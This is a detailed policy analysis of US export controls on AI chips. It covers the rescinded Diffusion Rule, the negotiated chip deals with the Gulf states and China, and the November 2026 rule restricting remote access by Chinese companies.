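The word "trusted" caused the most offence in Europe. On the day BIS released the rule, *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* expressed the European Commission's concern and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Virkkunen and Šefčovič wanted the whole EU to be able to buy American AI chips without limits.

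The EU also objected on legal and economic grounds. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for a debate that February, reports members' concern that sorting EU countries into different tiers would challenge the single market and the EU's common approach to AI. The single market is supposed to let companies from any member state do business throughout the EU on equal terms. Under the rule, a German company could have filled a data centre in Berlin with American chips without a licence, but a Polish competitor also building in Berlin could not.

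Poland reacted most strongly. Its president, Andrzej Duda, complained that the United States had put the country in a "second basket" and expected this to harm Poland, according to Small Wars Journal. PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* reports that the Polish embassy asked Washington to explain the decision. Yet government sources said in Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies US restricts AI chip exports to Poland* (2025) that Poland was using less than 10% of its new limit. The deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, called the policy a problem "in the longer term". Poland was in no danger of running out of chips in 2025, so its complaint was about its standing as an ally and its plans to become a centre for AI.

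According to CSIS, Washington left these countries out because it wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement closely matched its own, and a loyal military ally might still lack the officials to stop chips from being resold. That test is defensible, but countries need to know how to pass it. CSIS recommended publishing clear requirements for promotion to the first tier and creating an intermediate class for countries with large investments at risk.

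### Whether Huawei could take over the market

Companies' main objection was that China would sell to anyone the United States turned away, which trade analysts call backfilling. Smith wrote that the rule would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" and recalled how quickly Chinese companies had spread their 5G telephone equipment a decade earlier. Biden's officials had discussed this risk for a year. According to Winter-Levy, they concluded that China could not export AI chips in large numbers while it was still smuggling and stockpiling foreign ones for its own use.

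Estimates from the time support them, although the estimates differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump administration's head of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year and would deliver most of them within China, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). SemiAnalysis had projected 1.8 million by the end of 2025. CSIS compares that figure with 14.3 million AI chips in American data centres. Kessler was answering lawmakers who feared that the controls were failing, so he had a reason to prefer a low number. The higher projection may also include chips from before 2025.

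CSIS cites Miller's estimate that Huawei's Ascend 910B performs 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with about 989 trillion for the H100. At the top of that range, Kessler's 200,000 chips equal about 81,000 H100s, less than the rule's basic allocations for two middle-tier countries. Even if the chips were twice as fast, Huawei's entire output would cover the allocations of only three countries and leave nothing for China. The SemiAnalysis figure gives about 728,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 14 countries. If Chinese customers took nine chips in ten, about 73,000 H100-equivalents would remain.

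Buyers would also have needed new software. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA, and Goodrich doubted that a company in Thailand, for example, had the skills to rebuild its systems for Huawei's tools. Of 263 AI models whose hardware the research group Epoch AI could identify, only two had used Huawei's Ascend chips. Goodrich said nobody had found a data centre outside China with Chinese AI chips equal to even 10,000 H100s. Goodrich expected countries that disliked the licensing process to buy Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the rule did not control, rather than Huawei's chips.

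On this evidence, the claim that Huawei would take over the market was wrong for 2025 but more plausible for later years. The rule's defenders recognized this. Heim thought the policy was most likely to fail if officials assumed China's weakness would last, and Kessler told Congress that China was "catching up quickly".

CSIS saw a different danger that did not depend on Huawei's factories. Middle-tier countries might pool their money to design modest chips good enough for everyday uses, and they could also build on open-weight models from China. CSIS thought the rule would last only while obeying it was less of a burden than switching to other technology, the alternatives remained inefficient, and China progressed more slowly than Washington expected.

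### Paperwork and commercial interests

Nvidia called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" and claimed it would do nothing for American security. It also complained that the rule covered technology in ordinary gaming computers, although the limits mostly did not apply to gaming chips.

Whether the rule would have slowed sales depended on the buyer. Heim noted that Microsoft had needed a licence for each shipment to the Emirates but under the rule could get a single approval for most of the world. Goodrich gave the example of a small cloud company in Nepal, which might never manage the application. CSIS worried about developers in between, which often borrow heavily to build data centres and count on filling them quickly. A few months' wait for approval could leave them with loan payments and no income. Many would probably have leased their buildings to American cloud companies that already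 had approval.

The rule's loudest critics had the most to lose from it. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors at over 80%. Oracle called the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea". It was planning to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia and would probably have exceeded the 7% limit for a single country. Microsoft's proposal would have removed the limits on its expansion but kept security standards that large cloud companies could meet more easily than their smaller rivals.

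The rule's supporters also had interests at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and one of its major investors, Amazon, was a likely candidate for universal approval. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA CEO Huang Backs AI Diffusion Rule Repeal, Calls It 'A Failure'* reports that Nvidia accused Anthropic of using policy to suppress competition.

Goodrich suggested comparing the companies' warnings with what the same companies told their shareholders. In earlier disputes over export controls, some companies had predicted disaster in public and then assured investors that the effect would be small.

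### The announcement of May 2025

CSIS had thought it more likely than not that Donald Trump would keep and expand the rule, since it gave Washington a strong bargaining tool. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Its main reasons, given in the Bureau of Industry and Security press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), were that the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

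Nvidia and Poland had made these complaints. The department did not argue that Huawei was about to take over the market, and a month later Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make few chips. The department also did not give up on controlling chips. Kessler promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries, and BIS issued new guidance on diversion and on Chinese chips the same day. The law firm Steptoe concluded that the administration was changing its strategy without retreating from export controls, and noted that the older chip rules still applied.

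BIS said it would publish a regulation to cancel the rule formally, and would later issue a replacement. Kessler told enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime.

### A rule in force but not enforced

A US agency cannot cancel a regulation with a press release, so the Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations after the announcement. BIS formally withdrew it only in November 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Until then, the regulations still required a licence to export, for example, 5,000 H100s to India, but BIS had announced that it would not enforce the requirement.

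In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires agencies to submit each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect, and the Commerce Department had not submitted the announcement. Once a rule is submitted, Congress has 60 days to use special procedures to reject it.

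GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, found that the press release's plan to rescind the Diffusion Rule was not ready for review, because the department had not yet taken the legal steps to do so. But it found that the press release's order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

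GAO began with the legal definition of a rule, which is an agency statement that applies in the future and sets out law, policy or procedure. The press release met this definition because it told everyone subject to the Diffusion Rule how the department would behave from then on. The department replied that the release was only a first step towards a new regulation, and cited a court's test for when an agency's action is final. GAO answered that the test determines when someone can sue an agency, not when Congress may review its work. In any case, the order was not provisional. The department had not published a draft or asked for comments.

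The harder question was whether the order fell under an exception for internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. Agencies choose which violations to pursue, and GAO does not treat every such choice as a rule. The department relied on a 2018 decision about a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally. GAO had exempted that policy because it did not change immigration law or migrants' rights under it.

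GAO found the chip case different because BIS had stopped applying an entire set of requirements to everyone. Companies no longer had to get the licences, file the reports or meet the conditions that the Diffusion Rule required. A closer comparison was a case from January 2026, in which GAO held that the credit union regulator's press statement ending a duty to report overdraft fee income was a rule. The Commerce Department had also weakened its own case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to treat the policy as an internal matter.

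The decision gave Congress grounds to vote on the non-enforcement policy, but it did not make BIS start enforcing the Diffusion Rule. A resolution rejecting the policy would have needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. For exporters, the main result was uncertainty. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the rule remained legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. Companies could argue that they had relied on the department's announcement, but a later administration might not have accepted that. Although BIS had told its officials to ignore the rule, Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their shipments against it.

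## Access by negotiated deal

After dropping the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the Trump administration began to negotiate access to chips one buyer at a time. Under access by deal, a government agrees terms with a particular country or company instead of publishing the same terms for a whole class. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed licences for AI chips since 2023, so this took no new regulation. BIS could attach conditions to each licence, and the White House could ask for things unrelated to the security of the chips, such as investment in the United States or support for its foreign policy. Officials could also change the terms at the next application. A company in Riyadh had to ask how many chips it could buy, whereas the tiers would have set out its limit in the regulations.

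The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this approach "Compute Diplomacy" and describes the Gulf agreements as a precedent for later ones.

### The Gulf agreements

On 15 May 2025 President Trump unveiled an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site with a first data centre of 1 gigawatt. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus, and American companies would operate the data centres and sell cloud services from them to customers across the region. The two governments reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the Emirates promised strict measures against diversion.

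The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) describes an exchange in which Washington would support the data centres and both governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. The framework does not specify a number of chips.

The Emirates put their planned investment at $1.4 trillion. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026), that sum covers ten years and includes energy and manufacturing, so it is not just the price of the chips. Tom's Hardware reports that licences for Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chipmaker, to supply the Emirates linked investment to chips more directly, by requiring the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. Tom's Hardware reckons that the same term would make chips twice as expensive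 for other countries. That overstates the cost, because the investor gets a share of a data centre in return, but a buyer would still need twice the capital.

The first large licences came on 19 November 2025, when the US Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). By the conversion that CSIS used for the Diffusion Rule, that is about 133,000 H100s per company, more than two and a half times the rule's basic allocation for a country. But the rule would have let a national validated end user reach 100,000 by the end of 2025 and 120,000 early in 2026. The deals therefore gave the two companies roughly what the tiers would have allowed them if they had qualified.

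Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not specify and was still discussing with the companies. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, from the UAE Embassy, describes one safeguard, a monitoring system that G42 is piloting. The system uses cryptography to track every workload on G42's American chips and shows US partners in real time who is using them. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called it a voluntary framework.

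On the day of the announcement, Humain said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, while Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* puts its expected need at 400,000 over four years. The licence covered less than a tenth of either figure. Humain owns and runs some of its capacity, but foreign companies have a large part in the plans. Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA* reports that Amazon's cloud business will install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia processors in Riyadh, and that Humain is working with Elon Musk's xAI on a site of more than 500 megawatts.

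Deliveries have been much smaller than the plans. Humain's first Nvidia shipment arrived around the end of 2025. At the end of August 2026, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that a system of AMD chips was serving customers (TradeArabia, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). In October, Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 more processors and up to 84 megawatts of capacity. Work is due to start late in 2026, with the larger installations from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer will take 50 of those megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

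The Emirates waited longer. Their ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first delivery on 8 May 2026, almost a year after the unveiling. He said the first 200 megawatts would be running "very soon", and the embassy later gave a target of 500 megawatts by the end of the year.

Humain's October plan works out at about 3.1 kilowatts per processor. At that rate, G42's 35,000 chips would use about 110 megawatts, or 2% of the finished campus's power capacity. Chips for the rest of the campus depended on further approvals at least until July 2026, when BIS let the Emirati government and approved companies in the UAE buy chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

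### The replacement rule that never appeared

BIS had promised to replace the Diffusion Rule with something simpler. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes the government's regulatory agenda, which described "a more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI securely. BIS sent a rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March.

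Journalists saw drafts in the meantime. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report, gives the fullest account of the conditions, which grew with the size of the installation:

| Chips in the installation | Reported conditions |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | Possibly a licence, unless the seller monitored the chips and the buyer accepted software that stopped them from being linked into a cluster |
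| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to Washington |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

For the top band, Reuters presents security guarantees and investment as alternatives, while Tom's Hardware describes the largest buyers as providing both. Tom's Hardware also states the thresholds in GB300s, which would make them generous compared with the Diffusion Rule's limits. A thousand GB300s equal about 3,800 H100s, more than twice what the rule let a middle-tier buyer import in a year without a licence. The top threshold equals about 760,000 H100s, well over twice the rule's highest limit for a national validated end user.

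For close allies, however, the draft was stricter than the Diffusion Rule because it would have required American approval for exports anywhere in the world, according to *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (Eastland, 2026). The Commerce Department said it was discussing how to formalise the approach behind its Middle East agreements. In effect, officials would have published the size bands but negotiated the terms of the largest orders.

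Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, thought such a rule could reduce diversion to China and make the biggest AI supercomputers more secure. But he saw no security reason for a worldwide licence requirement, and suspected the administration wanted leverage over its allies.

After the withdrawal, a US official said the text had only been a draft. A former official quoted in CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* blamed the withdrawal on disagreement inside the administration about how to combine global dominance in AI with national security. BIS issued no general replacement. Its November 2026 rule tightened licensing for particular countries and data centres but did not set out the terms of large deals.

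### Selling to China

Access for the embargoed tier also became negotiable. Nvidia had designed the H20, a slower chip, to comply with the 2023 controls on China. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the chip now needed a licence, which stopped sales, but in July it said it would grant the licences. Nvidia then agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The government did all this without publishing a new regulation. China then imposed its own ban on the H20, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*.

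In December 2025, after meeting President Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% fee. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes the H200 as roughly six times as powerful as the H20. The government collects the fee as an import tariff by requiring Nvidia to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China. It may have chosen this arrangement because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

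BIS wrote the permission into its January 2026 rule on case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026). The rule caps a seller's shipments of a product to China at half its shipments to American customers, measured in TPP and counted from the product's launch. If American customers had bought a million H200s, for example, all Chinese customers together could buy 500,000. Nvidia had already moved most of its production to newer chips, so the cap was unlikely to rise quickly.

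The seller must also show that the exports will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for American customers. Before export, an American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must check the speed and memory of a sample of chips from each shipment.

Other conditions concern the buyer, which must explain how it screens its customers and guards the site. If the buyer rents out the chips, the seller must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. In that case, the buyer also may not share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone BIS does not know about, unless BIS agrees. Military and weapons uses are forbidden.

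BIS relaxed its policy only for shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. ByteDance therefore had a chance of getting a licence to install H200s in Beijing, but it still faced a presumption of denial for the same chips in its own data centre in Malaysia.

Officials could add further limits in the licences. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* mentions a possible cap of 75,000 Nvidia and AMD chips combined per Chinese customer. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that by August the cap was understood to be 100,000, though neither figure is in the regulation.

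### China's response

By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200 chips, about three times what Nvidia had in stock. Their government was less keen, because it feared that imports would slow the growth of China's own chip industry. Officials considered making companies buy a set proportion of domestic chips with each H200.

In January 2026 Beijing approved more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent (Geo News, *Nvidia's first H200 chip shipment granted approval to enter China*, 2026). In March it gave Nvidia a further, long-awaited approval (The Decoder, *Beijing approves Nvidia's H200 chip sales*), and Nvidia restarted its supply chain. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain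 ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each that summer (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). James explains that Beijing was issuing import licences case by case, and that most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland.

By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to sources quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, so the chips lacked only Beijing's permission. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies they could train models on a limited number of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should prefer Chinese chips for running the models.

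The restriction was expensive for Chinese companies. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that US rules allowed.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. At $27,000 per chip, the price ServerNews gave in December 2025, this would be about 89,000 H200s. The true number may be lower because the sum includes other chips of the same generation, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* points out. The stock in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at that price, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of it as sold in that quarter.

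On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China, and gave no reason. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for the shipments, had stepped down the week before. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), said China had largely refused delivery before Nvidia's decision. Washington had reversed one of its main controls on China partly to keep Chinese developers using American technology, but Beijing had let in only a small part of the chips it was offered.

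### Deals compared with published tiers

Published tiers should make it easier for companies to plan, although the Diffusion Rule did not last long enough to test this. The Gulf companies waited six months between the announcements and their licences. After Humain got its approval, Amit Jain, who runs the video AI company Luma AI, told Semafor that "the biggest uncertainty" had gone, and his company prepared to move work to Saudi Arabia. But a licence for 35,000 chips does not guarantee approval for more.

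How long a deal lasts also depends on what supports it. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the Gulf contracts rest on agreements between governments and should continue after Huang's departure, though with less momentum. The H200 sales had weaker support. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* links the permission for those sales to Huang's strong personal relationship with Trump. Some members of Congress now want to write chip controls into the annual defence bill, which would leave the White House less to bargain with.

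The Emirates preferred a published status. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Emirati officials had lobbied the White House for the July 2026 change and pointed out that India had received better trade terms after becoming a major US defence partner.

Deals give Washington more leverage, at least over a buyer with no comparable supplier. The Diffusion Rule required little of its first-tier partners beyond controls on diversion. The Trump administration obtained more from the Emirates alone: promises of investment, a monitoring system and a public commitment to American technology. "We are not hedging," Al Otaiba said. The same method failed with China, whose government was willing to let its companies face shortages. Charging for access also creates a conflict within the US government, since officials who judge the security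 risk of a sale know that a refusal will cost the Treasury money.

Favouritism is harder to rule out when terms are private. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser, controls G42. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, he and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest, which the White House denies. American officials say the Emirates gained better access because they helped in the war against Iran. That is plausible, and the timing of the investment does not prove that it secured any chips. But the Commerce Department has not published a standard that G42 had to meet, so outsiders cannot check the explanation. Poland also found the Diffusion Rule's criteria vague, but it could see which countries had received better terms.

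A deal can allow stricter enforcement at a single site than a general rule can. Under the Diffusion Rule, validated companies would have reported their chips twice a year, whereas G42's system is meant to track chip use continuously. But G42 adopted that system voluntarily and runs it itself, and BIS has to supervise different terms for every deal. Sam Winter-Levy, now at the Carnegie Endowment, expects Nvidia to focus more on end-use checks in the Gulf after Huang's departure. In China, the checks are weakest after delivery. An American laboratory can measure an H200 before it leaves the country, but afterwards BIS relies largely on what the buyer tells the seller about who is using it.

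## Access decided by who uses the chips

Tiers and deals both govern who may buy AI chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy them can still rent them, because data centre owners can sell computing power over a network to customers anywhere. Until late 2026, US officials did not restrict most of this remote access. BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in force since 19 November 2026, makes access depend on who the user is.

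### Rented chips and smuggled chips

The largest reported rental is in Malaysia, where ByteDance used a company called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani reportedly had before. Alibaba was reportedly training its latest Qwen models in South-East Asian data centres. The committee took both cases from published reports, so the figures are approximate.

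By CSIS's conversion, 36,000 B200s equal about 82,000 H100s, which roughly matches the low estimate of Huawei's output for 2025. That estimate assumed the Ascend 910B, and Huawei's newer 910C is faster. Even so, one rental abroad could give ByteDance computing power equal to a large fraction of what Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produced in a year.

Smuggling, unlike most renting, was illegal, and the committee lists several prosecutions. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals whose company, ALX Solutions, had allegedly sent China chips worth tens of millions of dollars, including at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations involving chips worth billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no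 sell’*.

Before the rule, the case that drew the most attention was that of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* cites press reports that Megaspeed had become Nvidia's largest buyer in South-East Asia and that Alibaba, its largest customer, lent it money through subsidiaries in 2024. An investigation published in October 2025 claimed that Megaspeed had moved about $2 billion of chips into China. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports a later allegation that shipments worth more than $7.5 billion were passed to Chinese companies through subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion.

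US investigators opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, but Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary, kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. Indonesian officials who inspected another subsidiary found server racks without graphics processors, which suggests that nobody had installed the chips there but does not show where they went. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

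If Megaspeed kept the chips in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba, it did what other data centres in the region were doing openly, but if it sent them to China without a licence, it broke American law. BIS wrote separate controls for renting chips and for diverting them.

### The limit of 12 million TPP

The control on renting covers the chips in entry 3A090 and the servers in 4A090. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips or servers are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country in group D:5. This includes subsidiaries based elsewhere if their ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

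The limit equals just under 760 H100s, but only about 330 B200s or 200 GB300s. It applies to the computing power that the Chinese companies can use, regardless of the data centre's size. An operator with 50,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a Chinese retailer, but an operator with 800 would exceed the limit by renting the retailer all of them.

BIS set the limit far below what developers need to train the most advanced models. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Diffusion Rule. The control therefore also covers training smaller models and running finished ones for customers.

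Lawyers describe differently how computing power counts toward the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to track computing power for each customer group, which implies a separate limit for each. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the access that covered companies receive, which could mean their combined access. Two unrelated Chinese customers with 500 H100s each would both be below the limit on the first reading, but together they would exceed it on the second.

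Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among sites. BIS adds up "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single whole, whether their connection is physical or digital. Suppose that a company in Europe rents a Chinese developer 500 H100s in Frankfurt and 400 in Helsinki:

| Site | H100s rented to the developer | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 500 | 7.9 million |
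| Helsinki | 400 | 6.3 million |
| Both, if linked | 900 | 14.2 million |

Neither site exceeds the limit alone, but the total does if the developer's software treats the 900 chips as one pool. Anyone who knowingly ships additional advanced chips to either site then needs a licence. The wording appears to cover chips meant for other customers as well. The company could avoid this by cutting the developer's share to 759 chips or by running the two sites independently.

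### Indirect customers and presumed knowledge

BIS also counts some computing power that a Chinese company never rents itself. The limit applies to access "to or for" such a company. Holland & Knight quote BIS's explanation that this includes a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. The rule calls them "super intelligence" models, the term US documents now use for AI. A Singapore software company that rents 1,000 H100s to build a model for a bank in Shanghai would be covered. A European developer that rents the same number and supplies its model to a Chinese manufacturer apparently might be covered too.

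The exporter must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. Without this presumption, exporters would have had a reason not to ask. Katten notes that the exporter can still resolve doubts about the use before shipping.

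The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later switches its chips to a forbidden use, BIS treats the switch as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips don't move, and the data centre needs permission beforehand. WilmerHale points out that BIS made no exception for data centres run by American companies.

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that they face "future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant", although A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP. BIS will judge applications case by case but has not published the factors it will weigh. It also has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting for a decision at the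 deadline.

BIS exempted computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. ByteDance, for example, could rent any number of chips to choose videos for TikTok users, provided the supplier reported the arrangement. The exemption ends if the system generates text, images, video or software. Katten found that the rule's binding text exempts operators serving recommender systems, but its introduction says they need a licence after 90 days.

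### An older control with a wider reading

On 31 May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that the 2023 control on supplying Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries still applied despite the pause in enforcing the Diffusion Rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, took the reminder as a sign that American companies had been selling chips to such subsidiaries illegally.

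In November BIS went further, declaring that the 2023 control also applies when a Chinese company buys the chips through someone else or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS presented this as the control's original meaning and told companies that had broken it to report themselves. Yet the House committee had described restrictions on cloud access to advanced chips as "non-existent". An operator that filled a site with Nvidia chips in 2024 and rented all of it to Alibaba might have thought no restriction applied, and could now face an investigation.

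### Licences for five more countries

Checks on customers do little to stop chips from disappearing before anyone installs them. BIS therefore added a destination control for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion. It now requires a licence to send advanced chips to these countries or transfer them within their borders. BIS judges applications case by case, considering American security, the quality of the country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement.

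Washington had different reasons for choosing Brazil than for choosing Singapore. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reports that Washington cited Brazil's fast-growing data-centre industry and Huawei's cloud operations there, but did not accuse the country of deliberately diverting chips. Buying from both blocs thus counted against a country even without a smuggling case.

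Recipients need no licence if they, or their ultimate parent, are based in the United States. The supplier instead sends BIS a monthly report listing the companies involved and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the final destination. Amazon can therefore fill a data centre near Kuala Lumpur with Nvidia chips, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence to do the same. Amazon would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP of that capacity to a Chinese company.

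A Malaysian company that wants 60,000 H100s no longer faces a fixed cap, but it has no presumption of approval and no published number to plan around.

BIS can add more countries to the list. Under the rule, the Commerce Department also monitors governments that tolerate evasion. Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) lists the possible consequences: restrictions on imports from the country, controls on other kinds of chips, and a lower place in the American system of country groups.

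The United Arab Emirates kept the better terms it won in July 2026, when BIS also moved it into group A:5 (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). Most shipments of advanced chips to the Emirates still need a licence, with a presumption of approval, but they need none if the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved organisations. The control on renting still applies, so even an approved Emirati company needs a licence before renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

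BIS also tightened the rules for chip factories. In 2024 researchers found that TSMC had made part of Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC had made nearly three million of these parts for Sophgo, a Chinese designer that passed them to Huawei. Factories now need a licence to transfer advanced data-centre chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". Designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, and Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved.

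### The repeal of the Diffusion Rule, and whether the tiers are back

When BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule, it removed the three tiers, the small-order exception, the special status for data centres and the control on unpublished model weights. It kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so a server built in Taiwan or Mexico around a controlled chip is still subject to American export law.

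One law firm's briefing nevertheless has the title Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The two rules compare as follows:

| Point | Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips need a licence | Everywhere, with an exception for buyers from 18 partners | About 45 countries |
| Maximum for a country | 790 million TPP to the end of 2027, or up to double with an agreement | None |
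| Small orders | No licence for up to 26.9 million TPP a year | No such exception |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Limits aimed at training the most advanced models | Licence above 12 million TPP, except for recommender systems |
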